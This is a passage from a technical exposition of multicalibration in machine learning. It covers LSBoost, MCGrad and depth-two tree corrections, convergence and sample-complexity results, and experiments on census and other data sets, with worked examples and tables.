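In round 1, splitting on a reduces the error by 0.04, while splitting on b would reduce it by only 0.01. The result is the best single tree for the whole population, but it has two new level sets, and b is correlated with the outcome in both. One round of regression is not enough in general because each refit changes the level sets on which the predictor has to pass the test. Round 3 does not reduce the error further, so the algorithm stops and returns f*. It took two rounds to reach f*, and the general bound allowed 200.

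LSBoost can also start from an existing model. Given the b-only predictor, which returns 0.4 or 0.6 and has an error of 0.24, it splits both level sets on a and reaches f* in one round.

The result depends on m. Since m = 2B/α, the stopping threshold α/(2B) equals 1/m, so with m = 10 the algorithm stops when a round reduces the error by less than 0.1. The first round reduces it by 0.04, so LSBoost discards this round and returns the constant 0.5. The theorem still holds, but with B = 1 and m = 10 it guarantees only that K2 is at most 0.2. The constant is well within this bound, because its average absolute distance from f* is 0.2, so no function of a and b with values between −1 and 1 can have a violation above 0.2, or a K2 above 0.04.

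The problem here comes from tying the threshold to a worst-case estimate of the rounding error, not from the grid itself, since all the predictions in the table are multiples of 0.1. For regression trees, this estimate is far too high. The best tree predicts the average outcome in each of its end groups, and moving a group's prediction away from that average by d adds exactly d² to the group's squared error. Rounding therefore adds at most 1/(4m²) to the squared error, rather than 1/m. With m = 10, this is 0.0025, which is small enough for the proof to work with α = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.005. With these settings, the algorithm goes through the same rounds as in the table.

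No choice of m helps in the a ≠ b example, where the probability of yes is 0.8 if the features differ and 0.2 if they are equal. No single split improves on the constant 0.5, so the first round changes nothing and LSBoost returns the constant, with an error of 0.25. This output satisfies the guarantee because it is multicalibrated with respect to one-split trees.

An initial predictor with higher error would succeed if it separated the cases by a. For example, a predictor that returns 0.4 when a = 0 and 0.6 when a = 1 has a squared error of 0.26, since both values are 0.1 away from the average outcome of 0.5. Splitting each of its level sets on b gives the true probabilities, so one round reduces the error to 0.16. The initial predictor therefore matters for how it groups the cases as well as for its accuracy.

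### LSBoost as a boosting algorithm

Boosting combines many weak models, each only slightly better than a trivial one, into a strong model. Schapire introduced it for classification in 1990. In LSBoost, the trivial model is the best constant predictor, and a strong model has squared error close to that of f*.

The analysis uses the weak learning condition with a margin γ, this time for every set with positive probability. If f* beats the best constant on such a set by more than γ, then some h in H must also beat that constant by more than γ. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that under this condition, LSBoost with α/B = γ² keeps at most 2/γ² rounds and returns a predictor whose squared error exceeds that of f* by at most 2γ. These settings give m = 2/γ² and a stopping threshold of γ²/2.

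The proof again uses the discarded round. That round reduced the error by less than γ²/2 after rounding, and rounding increased the error by at most 1/m = γ²/2, so the fitted functions reduced the error by less than γ² before rounding. If H contains the constants, the fitted functions reduce the error by at least the calibration penalty, so the penalty is below γ².

The rest of the excess error is the amount by which f* improves on the best constant in each level set. Where this amount is above γ, the fitted function also gains more than γ. These level sets must together hold less than a share γ of the population, or the total gain would exceed γ². In them, f* improves on the best constant by at most 1/4, the largest possible variance of an outcome between 0 and 1, so they add at most γ/4 to the excess. The other level sets together add at most γ. The total excess is below γ² + γ/4 + γ, which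 is less than 2γ for any γ below 3/4.

The published proof applies the condition directly to v, although v may not be the best constant on its level set. Treating the calibration penalty separately avoids this problem but requires H to contain the constants. Any non-empty class closed under affine transformations contains them.

The guarantee is weak unless γ is very small. The settings in the table correspond to γ = 0.1, which allows an excess error of 0.2. In that example, the constant 0.5 has an excess of only 0.05. In the a ≠ b example, the condition with γ = 0.1 places no requirement on H, because f* never improves on the best constant by more than 0.09. Setting γ = 0.01 guarantees an excess of at most 0.02, but requires a grid of 20,000 steps and allows up to 20,000 rounds. A data set of 400,000 cases would then have about 20 cases per level set.

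### How it differs from gradient boosting

Gradient boosting, which Friedman introduced in 2001, is the usual way to boost regression models. Each round fits one function to the residuals of all the cases and adds it, usually scaled down, to the current predictor. LSBoost instead fits a separate function to the original outcomes in each level set and replaces the old predictions there with that function's values.

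The two kinds of update can coincide on a single level set. If H contains h + d for every h in H and every constant d, then fitting the residuals y − v and adding v gives the same predictions as fitting y. So when both methods start from a constant predictor, a full step of gradient boosting matches the first round of LSBoost, apart from rounding. The methods diverge once the predictor has several level sets.

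LSBoost and gradient boosting give different results in the patchwork example, where a raises the probability of yes when b = 0 and lowers it when b = 1. With linear functions, both methods first arrive at the best linear function. Gradient boosting cannot improve on it, because a sum of linear functions is linear. LSBoost then fits a separate linear function in each of the two level sets, which gives f*.

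Keeping the original outcomes also simplifies the theory. Globus-Harris and colleagues explain that earlier analyses of boosting for regression required the weak learner to succeed on relabelled data, such as residuals. Under those conditions, boosting could drive the error to zero, which is possible only if the inputs determine the outcome. LSBoost runs regressions only on subsets of the original data, so its weak learning condition can refer to f* and allow for noise that no predictor can remove.

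### Experiments

Globus-Harris and colleagues first tested LSBoost on two artificial surfaces, each with a million points and two features. The outcomes were the surface's values, without noise. The first surface consists of four bowls arranged symmetrically around the origin. With one-split trees and 500 level sets, LSBoost ran for 199 rounds. The first rounds used only a few level sets, and later rounds filled the rest and made finer adjustments. The resulting predictor also approximately reproduced the surface on a million new points.

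This surface suits one-split trees because its formula simplifies to (|x₁| − 1)² + (|x₂| − 1)², a sum of one curve for each feature. The previous section showed that exact multicalibration with respect to one-split trees is enough to match any such sum. The second surface, the hilly one that LSBoost recovered with regression trees but not with linear functions, is a harder test because the effect of each feature depends on the value of the other.

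The third test used US Census data on 500,000 people, with 80 percent of them used for training. The task was to predict annual income from ten features, including age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. The researchers capped incomes at $100,000 and rescaled them to the range from 0 to 1. They compared LSBoost with gradient boosting on squared error and on mean squared calibration error.

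With one-split trees, LSBoost had lower squared error on the test data than gradient boosting throughout the first hundred rounds, and much lower calibration error. With deeper trees, LSBoost overfitted more than gradient boosting, adapting to chance patterns in the training data. Gradient boosting reached a lower squared error in that case, although it did not minimise calibration error. With linear functions, gradient boosting could not reduce either kind of error, for the same reason as in the patchwork example.

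Comparing the algorithms by rounds favours LSBoost, because one of its rounds fits many functions while a round of gradient boosting fits only one. The calibration measure covers only part of the guarantee, because it tests only the constant function in H.

A rough calculation suggests why deeper trees overfit. With 400,000 training cases and 300 level sets, each level set has about 1,300 cases. A tree of depth three divides these into eight groups of about 170. If incomes within a group have a standard deviation of 0.3, the group's average has a standard error of about 0.023, or seven steps of the grid. Chance can therefore move many cases into a different level set, and the next round fits new trees to these changed level sets. The stopping rule doesn't detect this because it uses the training error. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest testing each update on separate data, penalising complexity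 or mixing old and new predictions.

LSBoost was faster to train. Its regressions within a round are independent of one another, so different processors can run them at the same time. The researchers measured the time in seconds needed to train 1,000 trees on the Census data, using the gradient boosting in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, for comparison:

| Depth of trees | LSBoost, 50 level sets | LSBoost, 100 level sets | LSBoost, 300 level sets | Gradient boosting |
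|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7 | 42.0 | 32.8 | 116.5 |
| 2 | 42.9 | 36.3 | 36.6 | 231.7 |
| 3 | 46.4 | 40.9 | 27.1 | 336.9 |

The advantage is smaller for short runs. LSBoost with 50 level sets took 9.1 seconds to train 100 one-split trees, while gradient boosting took 12.0 seconds. In the early rounds, most level sets contain few cases or none, so there is little work to share among processors. The two methods also do different amounts of work for the same number of trees, because LSBoost trains each tree on one level set rather than on all the data.

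### The cost of rounding in every round

Rounding gives LSBoost a fixed, finite collection of level sets, but it can erase improvements. Suppose half the cases have a true probability of 0.46 and the other half 0.54, and a single split separates them. With m = 10, both fitted values round to 0.5. The predictor doesn't change, so later rounds cannot recover the difference.

A finer grid avoids this but leaves fewer cases in each level set. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* identifies this as a weakness of the standard algorithms, because they treat the level sets separately and each needs enough data for its fitted function to work on new cases. The paper also mentions a common belief that the effects of a badly chosen grid compound over the rounds. LSBoost keeps a round only if the error falls after rounding. This stopping rule limits the damage on the training data but does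 not guarantee this on new data.

*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) tested LSBoost with grids of 10 to 100 values on six tasks involving census records, images and online comments. It compared LSBoost with a version of the original approach that always corrects the group and level set with the largest error. On one measure, the highest smoothed calibration error in any group, LSBoost did better on every task and with every grid.

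LSBoost sometimes did worse than a simpler correction. In predicting income and travel time as numbers, a single linear model that made the predictions multiaccurate had a lower worst-group error than LSBoost with any of the six grids.

Grid size mattered most in predicting people's ages from photographs of their faces. The worst-group error was 0.111 without correction. LSBoost reduced it to 0.042 with 10 values and to 0.020 with 30. With 100 values the error was 0.051, even though Jin and colleagues had tuned the algorithm's other settings separately for each grid. On the skin-lesion task, the error stayed between 0.144 and 0.161 for all six grids, a range smaller than the typical variation between repeated runs.

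## Boosting without repeated rounding, and whether ordinary training is enough

LSBoost runs a separate regression on each level set, so it has to round its predictions in every iteration. Feature-augmented boosting avoids the rounding by giving the regression the current prediction as an extra input. A tree can then split on whether the prediction is at least 0.5, just as it splits on any other feature, so a single regression over all the cases can make different corrections at different prediction levels.

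In the patchwork example, the best linear function ignores a and returns 0.125 when b = 0 and 0.875 when b = 1. A tree that splits on the prediction at 0.5 and then on a has four leaves, each with an average residual of −0.125 or 0.125. Adding each leaf's average residual to its prediction gives f*.

### A single fit with depth-two trees

Jin and colleagues use trees of this kind to adjust an existing predictor, given a list of groups. Each tree splits once on a threshold for the existing prediction and once on membership in a group. LightGBM, a widely used boosting library, searches for the sum of trees that most reduces squared error when added to the predictor. If the predictor has finitely many values, such sums can add a different linear function of the group indicators on each level set. The method therefore resembles the first round of LSBoost without the rounding.

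The guarantee assumes loss saturation, meaning that a second run would reduce the squared error by at most some small ε. If rounding the final predictions to a grid adds r to the squared error, then K1 for the rounded predictor is at most √(ε + r) for every group.

To see why, suppose K1 equals s for some group. Correcting the group's predictions in each level set would reduce the squared error by at least s², because K2 is at least the square of K1. A second run on the unrounded predictor could do at least as well, since thresholds on the prediction can reproduce the grid. So s² is at most ε + r.

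The assumption can fail when the initial predictor carries no information. In the patchwork example, suppose the initial predictor returns 0.5 for everyone and the groups are a = 1 and b = 1. A threshold on a constant prediction can't separate people, so the first run returns the best linear function, and a second run reduces the error by a further 1/64. On the six real tasks Jin and colleagues tried, a second run never reduced the squared error on test data by more than about 0.0001. This figure doesn't include any gap between the trees LightGBM found and the best possible trees.

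The table gives the highest smoothed calibration error in any group. For LSBoost it shows the best of six grids.

| Task | No correction | Multiaccuracy only | LSBoost | Depth-two trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.291 | 0.169 | 0.144 | 0.089 |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.282 | 0.094 | 0.090 | 0.087 |
| Toxic comments | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Age from photographs | 0.111 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
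| Income | 0.155 | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.044 |
| Travel time | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.055 | 0.032 |

The differences between the last two columns for age and for income above $50,000 are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. In both cases, the depth-two trees still matched LSBoost without requiring a choice of grid.

### MCGrad

Tax and colleagues, most of them at Meta, repeat the fit over several rounds. Their algorithm, MCGrad, handles yes/no outcomes only. The user names the features that matter, such as age and country, and the trees find the groups. MCGrad minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. It adds corrections to the log-odds, log(f/(1 − f)), so the predictions always stay between 0 and 1. Given a base model, it works as follows:

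1. Set aside part of the data for validation.
2. Fit boosted trees to the outcomes, using the features and the current prediction as inputs, and add their output to the current log-odds.
3. Multiply the new log-odds by the constant that minimises log loss on the training data.
4. Return to step 2 for as long as log loss on the validation data keeps falling.
5. Run the chosen number of rounds again on all the data.

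One round is not always enough. After the first round, the new residuals have almost no correlation with any function that the trees can build from the features and the old prediction. Multicalibration requires this for functions of the features and the new prediction. The two conditions are the same only when a round leaves the predictions unchanged.

More rounds also increase overfitting. The validation step limits this, and if even the first round raises the validation loss, MCGrad returns the base model. MCGrad also has a safeguard for predictions close to 0 or 1. Among cases with very low predictions, a small end group may contain no yes outcomes by chance, and the trees would then push its predictions towards zero. MCGrad therefore requires the sum of f(x)(1 − f(x)) over each end group to be at least 20. When predictions are near 0.01, an end group needs about 2,000 cases to meet this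 requirement, with about 20 expected yes outcomes.

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public data sets ranging from 11,000 to 3.2 million cases, using logistic regression as the base model. They calculated the error with Guy and colleagues' signal-to-noise measure, first over a very large collection of automatically generated groups and then over a small set of named groups.

| Method | Average reduction, generated groups | Average reduction, named groups |
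|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Depth-two trees (Jin and colleagues) | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| Group-by-group correction (Hébert-Johnson and colleagues) | 1.4% | 36% |

Isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method, replaces predictions with a fitted increasing function of them and ignores groups. MCGrad had the lowest error on 10 of the 11 data sets for the generated groups, but on only 5 for the named groups. The depth-two trees and the group-by-group method receive the named groups as input, while MCGrad receives only the features that define them. MCGrad's main advantage is therefore not needing a list of groups in advance.

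Limiting MCGrad to one round more than doubled its error on six data sets. On four of the large Census data sets, the validation step selected between 20 and 35 rounds. MCGrad was also much faster when there were many groups. With 1,000, it took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with 1,292 for the depth-two trees and 5,019 for the group-by-group method.

MCGrad also reduced log loss by 10.4 percent on average. Some of this may be due to boosted trees being more flexible than logistic regression, since the comparison does not include boosted trees trained on their own. The tests in Meta's products are more informative because the 27 models on one of its platforms were already boosted trees. These models used Platt scaling, which recalibrates a score by fitting two numbers. Tax and colleagues compared each model in live experiments with a version that used MCGrad instead of Platt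 scaling, and the MCGrad version did significantly better in 24 of the 27.

On a second platform they compared models with and without MCGrad in two periods:

| | 120 models | 65 models |
|---|---|---|
| Share with lower log loss | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| Share with lower calibration error | 86% | 86% |
| Median change in log loss | −1.39% | −0.86% |
| Median change in calibration error | −54% | −58% |

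In the second period, calibration error rose by at least 26 percent for the worst-affected tenth of models. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and traced most of the problems to mistakes in how engineers had defined the training and test data. The production results show that the method is useful in practice, but they do not test multicalibration because they cover accuracy and overall calibration, not calibration within groups.

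### Why the predictions settle down

The argument for MCGrad depends on its predictions eventually no longer changing. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) proves that they do stop changing under certain conditions, and the main argument for squared error is short.

Let f be the predictor at the start of a round. Let g be the weighted sum of functions b(x, f(x)) that best fits the residuals on the training data. After subtracting g, the remaining residuals have zero correlation with every b, so

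average of b(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x)) = average of b(x, f(x)) · g(x).

The left side is the violation for b. The right side is at most the root mean square of b times that of g. So if the correction g is small, every violation is small.

The corrections have to become small because each one uses up some of the squared error. If the algorithm adds ηg, with a step size η between 0 and 1, the squared error falls by η(2 − η) times the average of g². The total fall cannot exceed the initial error, so in at least one of T rounds the root mean square of g is at most

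√(initial squared error / (η(2 − η)T)).

This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. With an initial error of 0.25 and full steps, it is 0.05 after 100 rounds and 0.025 after 400. Haimovich and colleagues prove the same rate for log loss if the log-odds stay bounded. If the trees in each round fall short of the best fit by ε in training loss, the violations may level off at an amount proportional to √ε.

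Convergence is much faster if the best fit changes smoothly with the predictions, because the corrections can then shrink by a constant factor in every round. Linear functions can meet this condition, but ordinary trees do not, because a tiny change in a prediction can move a case across a split. In experiments with ordinary trees on five data sets, the corrections still shrank at a roughly constant rate, though they slowed at the end on some data sets.

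None of this prevents overfitting. Haimovich and colleagues ran 20 rounds on each data set and averaged the results over 20 random divisions into training and test data. The training error fell throughout. The multicalibration error on test data reached its minimum within two rounds on the three data sets with at most 2,000 cases, and around round six on the two with more than 20,000. It then rose, by up to about a third on the smaller data sets, before levelling off. They recommend choosing the number of rounds on held-out data.

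They also bound the error on new cases for log loss. If the class has p functions and the sample has n cases, the number of rounds should grow like (n/p)^(1/3). The bound then shrinks like (p/n)^(1/6), so halving the bound takes 64 times as much data. They do not claim that this rate is the best possible. The result also requires functions that vary smoothly with the prediction, which again excludes ordinary trees.

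### What the updates must be able to express

In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon work out which corrections the class must contain for the usual definitions to hold. Their algorithm replaces f(x) in each round with the best function of x and f(x), and stops when a round reduces the squared error by less than α. The error starts at no more than 1, so the algorithm keeps the updates from at most 1/α rounds.

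Suppose the class contains the update f(x) + η · h(x) · w(f(x)) for every number η, where h is in H, the average of h(x)² is at most 1, and w is a function of the prediction with values between −1 and 1. When the algorithm stops, the average of h(x) · w(f(x)) · (y − f(x)) is at most √α in absolute value. A larger violation would allow another update to reduce squared error by more than α, by the same algebra that links the two.

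The available choices of w determine the guarantee. The table assumes that the final predictions are rounded to K intervals, except in the first row, which needs no rounding. The last column gives the bounds for a target error of 0.1, with 20 intervals for the prediction and, in the last row, J = 20 intervals for h(x).

| Updates the class must contain | Guarantee | Bound on the error | Most rounds needed |
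|---|---|---|---|
| Add a multiple of h(x) everywhere | Multiaccuracy | √α | 100 |
| Add it in one prediction interval | Multicalibration | K√α + 1/K | 160,000 |
| Add it in some intervals and subtract it in the others | Multicalibration | √α + 1/K | 400 |
| Add a constant where the prediction and h(x) each lie in a given interval | Level-set multicalibration | KJ√α + 1/K | 64 million |

An update that adds in some intervals and subtracts in others can correct every interval in the right direction at once. Without such updates, the proof has to bound the violation in each interval separately and add up the K bounds.

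Level-set multicalibration requires the average residual to be close to zero among cases that share both a prediction and a value of h, so it detects patterns that a correlation misses. In the a ≠ b example, the constant predictor 0.5 is multicalibrated with respect to linear functions. But it fails the level-set test for h(x) = (a + b)/2, because the average residual is 0.3 among cases with a + b = 1 and −0.3 among the others.

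If the updates cannot depend on the prediction, even ordinary calibration can fail. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon give an example in which x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the true probability is 0.4 below x = 0.5 and 0.6 above it. With linear updates, the best predictor is the line 0.35 + 0.3x. Where it predicts between 0.4 and 0.5, the true probability is always 0.4, so these predictions are 0.05 too high on average. Rounding the line does not correct this.

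The final rounding is also necessary in general. Suppose the true probability alternates between x + 0.1 and x − 0.1 over thousands of narrow intervals. Boosting with linear functions learns something close to f(x) = x. Almost every predicted value then occurs at only one x, where it is off by 0.1, so the calibration error is large. Rounding the predictions to wider intervals groups many neighbouring inputs together, and their errors cancel. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon prove that without rounding, the calibration error stays on the order of the size of the alternation, assuming that each regression finds the best fit and that the intervals are narrow enough for the number of rounds.

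Even with only one rounding step, level sets increase the amount of data needed, because a class that can treat K intervals differently is more complex. For decision trees, the sample size in the paper's bound grows with the square of K when K is large. Rounding once may still reduce the data needed in practice, because the trees people already use can often express updates that differ across intervals.

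Their worst-case guarantee holds for every h in H with a bounded average square. They describe the result of Haimovich and colleagues as an average-case guarantee because it bounds the combined size of the violations across all the functions. One violation can still be much larger than the average. If 1,000 functions have a root mean square violation of 0.01, one of them could have a violation of 0.32.

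This objection matters little for squared error on the training data, because the argument above bounds each function's violation separately. It matters more for new cases, where the bound treats the combined size of all the functions at any input as a constant. If 1,000 functions take only the values 1 and −1, one has to divide them by about 32 to bring their combined size down to 1. The bound then limits the root mean square of the original violations rather than the largest.

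### Can minimising the loss be enough?

All these methods correct a model after training it, which would be unnecessary if ordinary training already produced a multicalibrated predictor. Training over a small class may not produce one, as the best linear function in the patchwork example shows. But minimising squared error over a class that contains f* gives f* itself, which passes every test.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, test a network f with n nodes against all functions of x and f(x) that take values between −1 and 1 and that a smaller network with k nodes can compute. They prove that for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, every n-node network whose squared error is within ε of the lowest possible for its size has multicalibration violations of at most √(α + ε).

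Suppose k = 100, α = 0.01 and the network has the lowest possible error for its size, so ε = 0. If some test has a violation above 0.1, adding a multiple of that test to the network lowers the squared error by more than 0.01 and adds 102 nodes. Such a violation is therefore possible only at sizes where 102 extra nodes would lower the best achievable error by more than 0.01. Along the sizes n, n + 102, n + 204 and so on, this can happen at most 100 times, because the best achievable error starts at no more than 1 and never rises. There are 102 such sequences, so a violation above 0.1 is possible at no more than 10,200 sizes.

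The theorem does not identify those sizes. If a size is picked at random from the first million, the chance of an unlucky one is about 1 percent. But limiting violations to 0.01 instead of 0.1 requires α to be 0.0001, which raises the number of possible unlucky sizes to 1.02 million, so the theorem then guarantees nothing about any particular network with fewer than a million nodes.

Błasiok and colleagues show that adding a penalty of 1/N per node to the loss avoids the problem. If N is large enough, a correction that reduces the error by more than α outweighs the penalty for its extra nodes, so the network that minimises the penalised loss cannot have a large multicalibration violation.

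A more serious limit is that the theorem concerns networks with nearly the lowest possible error over the whole population. It does not show that the usual training methods find such networks, or how much data they would need. The paper warns against concluding that optimising neural networks makes them fair without extra effort.

### More training data or a separate correction?

Correcting a model after training usually takes data that could have been used to train it. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) studied whether to use data for training or correction. They ran 40,000 experiments with ten kinds of model on eight data sets, trying several collections of groups on each data set. The models ranged from simple decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters. They corrected the models with the original group-by-group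 algorithm and a 2023 method that treats multicalibration as a repeated game.

Hansen and colleagues varied the share of data they held out for the correction. When they tested ordinary training, the model trained on that share too. Models that were already calibrated tended to be relatively well multicalibrated without correction. On some tasks, ordinary recalibration such as isotonic regression gave better multicalibration than holding out data for a multicalibration algorithm. These algorithms had limited benefit on tabular data, meaning records with a fixed set of features.

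These results were for the algorithms of 2024, and later tests have been more favourable to post-processing. Jin and colleagues tested correction on six tasks, and it clearly reduced multicalibration error on all but travel time, where the initial model's error was already low. However, the uncorrected models were not trained on the data used for correction, and for the tabular tasks they were linear. The experiments therefore show that correction can help a given model, but not that it is the best use of the data.

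Tax and colleagues say their results contradict the 2024 study's findings that isotonic regression is often competitive and that multicalibration may reduce accuracy. The disagreement comes partly from the choice of starting model, since logistic regression leaves much more to correct than a flexible model does.

Simple recalibration can either reduce or increase multicalibration error. In one example from Guy and colleagues, using boosted trees on US Census Bureau survey data, isotonic regression lowered their multicalibration measure from 0.047 to 0.032, while Platt scaling raised it to 0.41. Platt scaling also raised the overall calibration error from 0.035 to 0.38, so the fitted adjustment was poor for the whole population, not only for some groups.

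A more accurate model can be worse calibrated within groups. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, simulated numerical outcomes that depended on five continuous features and two group indicators. Random forests, which average many trees, often had lower squared error than a linear model but could have larger average errors within groups. The linear model had an advantage because least squares makes it multiaccurate on its training data for any group whose indicator it includes. Its group errors grew when Ye and Li left the indicators out. They also found that continuing the correction for too long can increase prediction error, so the stopping point affects both accuracy and calibration.

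Choosing between ordinary training and post-processing therefore requires comparing them using the same total data, with one model trained on all of it and the other trained on part and corrected with the rest. Giving the correction step extra data would favour post-processing even if training on that data would have reduced error more.

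## What a check on data can establish, and for which population

So far, every violation and gain has been an average over a whole population. Developers and auditors have only a sample, and the people who later receive the predictions may come from a different population.

### Sampling error in one level set

The b-only predictor returns 0.4 when b = 0, and in that level set h(x) = a has a violation of 0.1. We can estimate this violation by averaging a(y − 0.4) over the sampled cases with this prediction. The standard deviation of a(y − 0.4) is 0.36, so the average over n such cases has a standard error of 0.36/√n. With 100 cases, the standard error is 0.036 and the estimate usually falls between 0.03 and 0.17. With 10,000 cases, the standard error is 0.0036 and the usual range is 0.093 to 0.107.

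If a function h and the outcome are uncorrelated in a level set, their correlation in a sample of n cases from that level set has a standard error of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 cases and 0.01 for 10,000. A sample of 10,000 spread evenly over 100 level sets has only 100 cases in each, so the standard error within each level set is about 0.1.

Testing many functions makes large chance correlations likely. Suppose we test 1,000 functions that are unrelated to the outcome and to one another. With 100 cases, the largest sample correlation will typically be about 0.33 in absolute value, which could easily be mistaken for a real violation. With 10,000 cases it will be about 0.034, and even a million functions would raise it only to about 0.05. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* proves a bound with this pattern on the error in estimating the largest violation. The bound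 grows with √(log(number of tests)/n), where n is the number of cases, and assumes that the predictor does not depend on the data used for the check.

### Checking on the data used for fitting

Without that separation, a check can mislead in both directions. For example, a level set might contain 100 cases, all with a true probability of 0.4 and each with 50 numerical features unrelated to the outcome. The constant 0.4 is the best possible predictor, with a squared error of 0.24. But a linear regression on the 50 features will fit chance patterns and cut the error on these cases by about half, to 0.12. Someone who measures the gain on the same cases would conclude that the constant is far from multicalibrated. If the features are normally distributed, the regression's error on new cases is about 0.5, roughly twice that of the constant.

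If the developer adopts the regression as the predictor and tests it for multiaccuracy on the same 100 cases, the test will find no violation, because least squares is always multiaccurate on its own training data. The regression passes even though it is much worse than the best predictor, which looked bad on the same data.

The usual remedy is to split the data into three parts. The developer uses the first to fit the predictor, the second to search for a function h that seems to improve on the predictor, and the third to measure the violation for that h. Because the developer tests only one function on the third part, the standard error for a single test applies. This protection weakens if the developer keeps revising the predictor in response to results on the third part, because those cases then become fitting data too.

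### A bound for LSBoost

Another approach is to prove a bound that holds for every predictor an algorithm could return, and therefore for the one it does return. Globus-Harris and colleagues do this for LSBoost, which refits its predictor on each level set and rounds the results to a grid.

The bound depends on how varied the possible outputs are. Let d be the pseudodimension of H, a measure of its richness that equals k + 1 for linear functions of k features. With m grid values, each round fits up to m functions and compares each one with m cutoffs to round it, which amounts to m² yes/no decisions. Since m = 2B/α and the algorithm keeps at most 2B/α rounds, the final predictor combines about (2B/α)³ decisions. Estimating the squared error of every possible output to within t then takes a sample size proportional to about

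d(B/α)³ / t².

To obtain multicalibration, set t = α/(4B). Suppose the output has a K2 above 2α in the population for some h with h(x)² at most B. Then one more refit, based on the whole population, would reduce the population's squared error by more than α/B. On the sample, the same refit would reduce the error by more than α/B − 2t = α/(2B), because the errors before and after it are each off by at most t. But LSBoost stopped because its own refit, which looks for the best fit to the sample, gained less than that. So K2 is at most 2α with high probability. (LSBoost picks the best fit before rounding, while the proof compares the two refits after rounding, so this step strictly needs some extra slack.)

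Substituting t = α/(4B) gives a sample size proportional to about d(B/α)⁵. Recent results measure error by K1, the average absolute violation, which is at most √K2. To guarantee a K1 of at most ε for functions between −1 and 1, we need α = ε²/2, so the sample size grows as dε^(−10), and halving ε multiplies it by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) gives the same power of ε for LSBoost.

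### How many cases multicalibration requires

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* also proves that no algorithm can reach a multicalibration error of ε with substantially fewer cases than the rate given earlier, about ε^(−3). Calibration alone takes only about ε^(−2) cases, because a learner can predict the average outcome for everyone, and that many cases are enough to estimate one average to within ε.

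Multicalibration can rule out this shortcut. The paper's hard example has about 1/ε distinct inputs in order, with true probabilities that rise in slightly irregular steps. With a small collection of groups, any predictor with low multicalibration error must be close to the true probability at most of the inputs. Estimating each of the 1/ε probabilities then takes about ε^(−2) cases, for a total of about ε^(−3).

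This requires the collection of groups to grow slowly as ε shrinks. With a fixed number of groups, one can divide people into cells by the groups they belong to and predict the average outcome in each cell. Three groups give at most eight cells, so the sample size still grows as ε^(−2). But 20 groups can give more than a million cells, and the ε^(−3) rate is then better for any realistic ε.

The algorithm that first achieved this rate returns a randomized predictor. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* shows that a deterministic predictor can achieve the same rate, using about (1/ε + log|H|)/ε² cases, where |H| is the number of functions in the class. Fixing the random draws in advance does not work in general. Suppose half the population has input x₁ and outcome no, and the other half has input x₂ and outcome yes. A randomized predictor returns 1/3 with probability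 2/3 and 2/3 with probability 1/3 for x₁, and the reverse for x₂. It is perfectly calibrated, because the outcome is yes in a third of the cases that receive 1/3 and in two thirds of those that receive 2/3. But if each input gets a fixed prediction of 1/3 or 2/3, the average calibration error is at least 1/6.

This problem arises only for inputs that make up a noticeable share of the population, because the effects of the fixed draws average out over rare inputs. The new method therefore computes a confidence interval from the data for the average outcome at each repeated input, and keeps the predictions near that interval. As an input occurs more often, its interval narrows and its fixed draw matters less.

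Both methods check every function in H one by one, which is impractical for large classes such as decision trees. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* studies learners that can reach the class only through an optimizer, which returns the best function for any weighted data set. Its tests take only the values 1 and −1, and d is now the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way. About d/ε³ cases are enough, compared with 1/ε³ + d/ε² for a learner that can list the class. When d is at least about 1/ε, no learner that makes a reasonable number of calls to the optimizer can manage with substantially fewer. The proof uses a class that mixes a few informative functions with exponentially many random ones, so the optimizer can always return a function that doesn't help the learner.

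The table evaluates these formulas for d = 100.

| Task | Growth in sample size | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | ε^(−2) | 400 | 10,000 |
| Multicalibration, listing the class | ε^(−3) + dε^(−2) | 48,000 | 2 million |
| Multicalibration through an optimizer | dε^(−3) | 800,000 | 100 million |
| LSBoost, proven bound | dε^(−10) | 10¹⁵ | 10²² |

The entries show how quickly the required sample size grows for the worst possible population. They are not suitable for planning sample sizes, because the formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors. The last row is only an upper bound. LSBoost produced useful predictors from 400,000 census records, and nobody has shown that it needs close to 10¹⁵.

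*Calibrated Multiaccuracy* proves that combining calibration with multiaccuracy takes about ε^(−5/2) cases with a randomized predictor and ε^(−8/3) without randomness, if the class is not too large. For ε = 0.01 these are 100,000 and about 215,000 cases, compared with a million for multicalibration, which takes about ε^(−3). Predicting other properties along with the mean takes more cases. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, prove that jointly predicting the mean, variance and skewness takes about ε^(−5).

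### Why checking can be harder than learning

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* shows that whether a predictor is easier to check than to build depends on which error the auditor wants to know.

The swap error allows a different function at each prediction value, so an auditor can treat the values separately. At each value, one call to the optimizer finds the function with the largest positive violation, and another finds the function with the largest negative violation. Auditing a predictor with m values therefore takes 2m calls.

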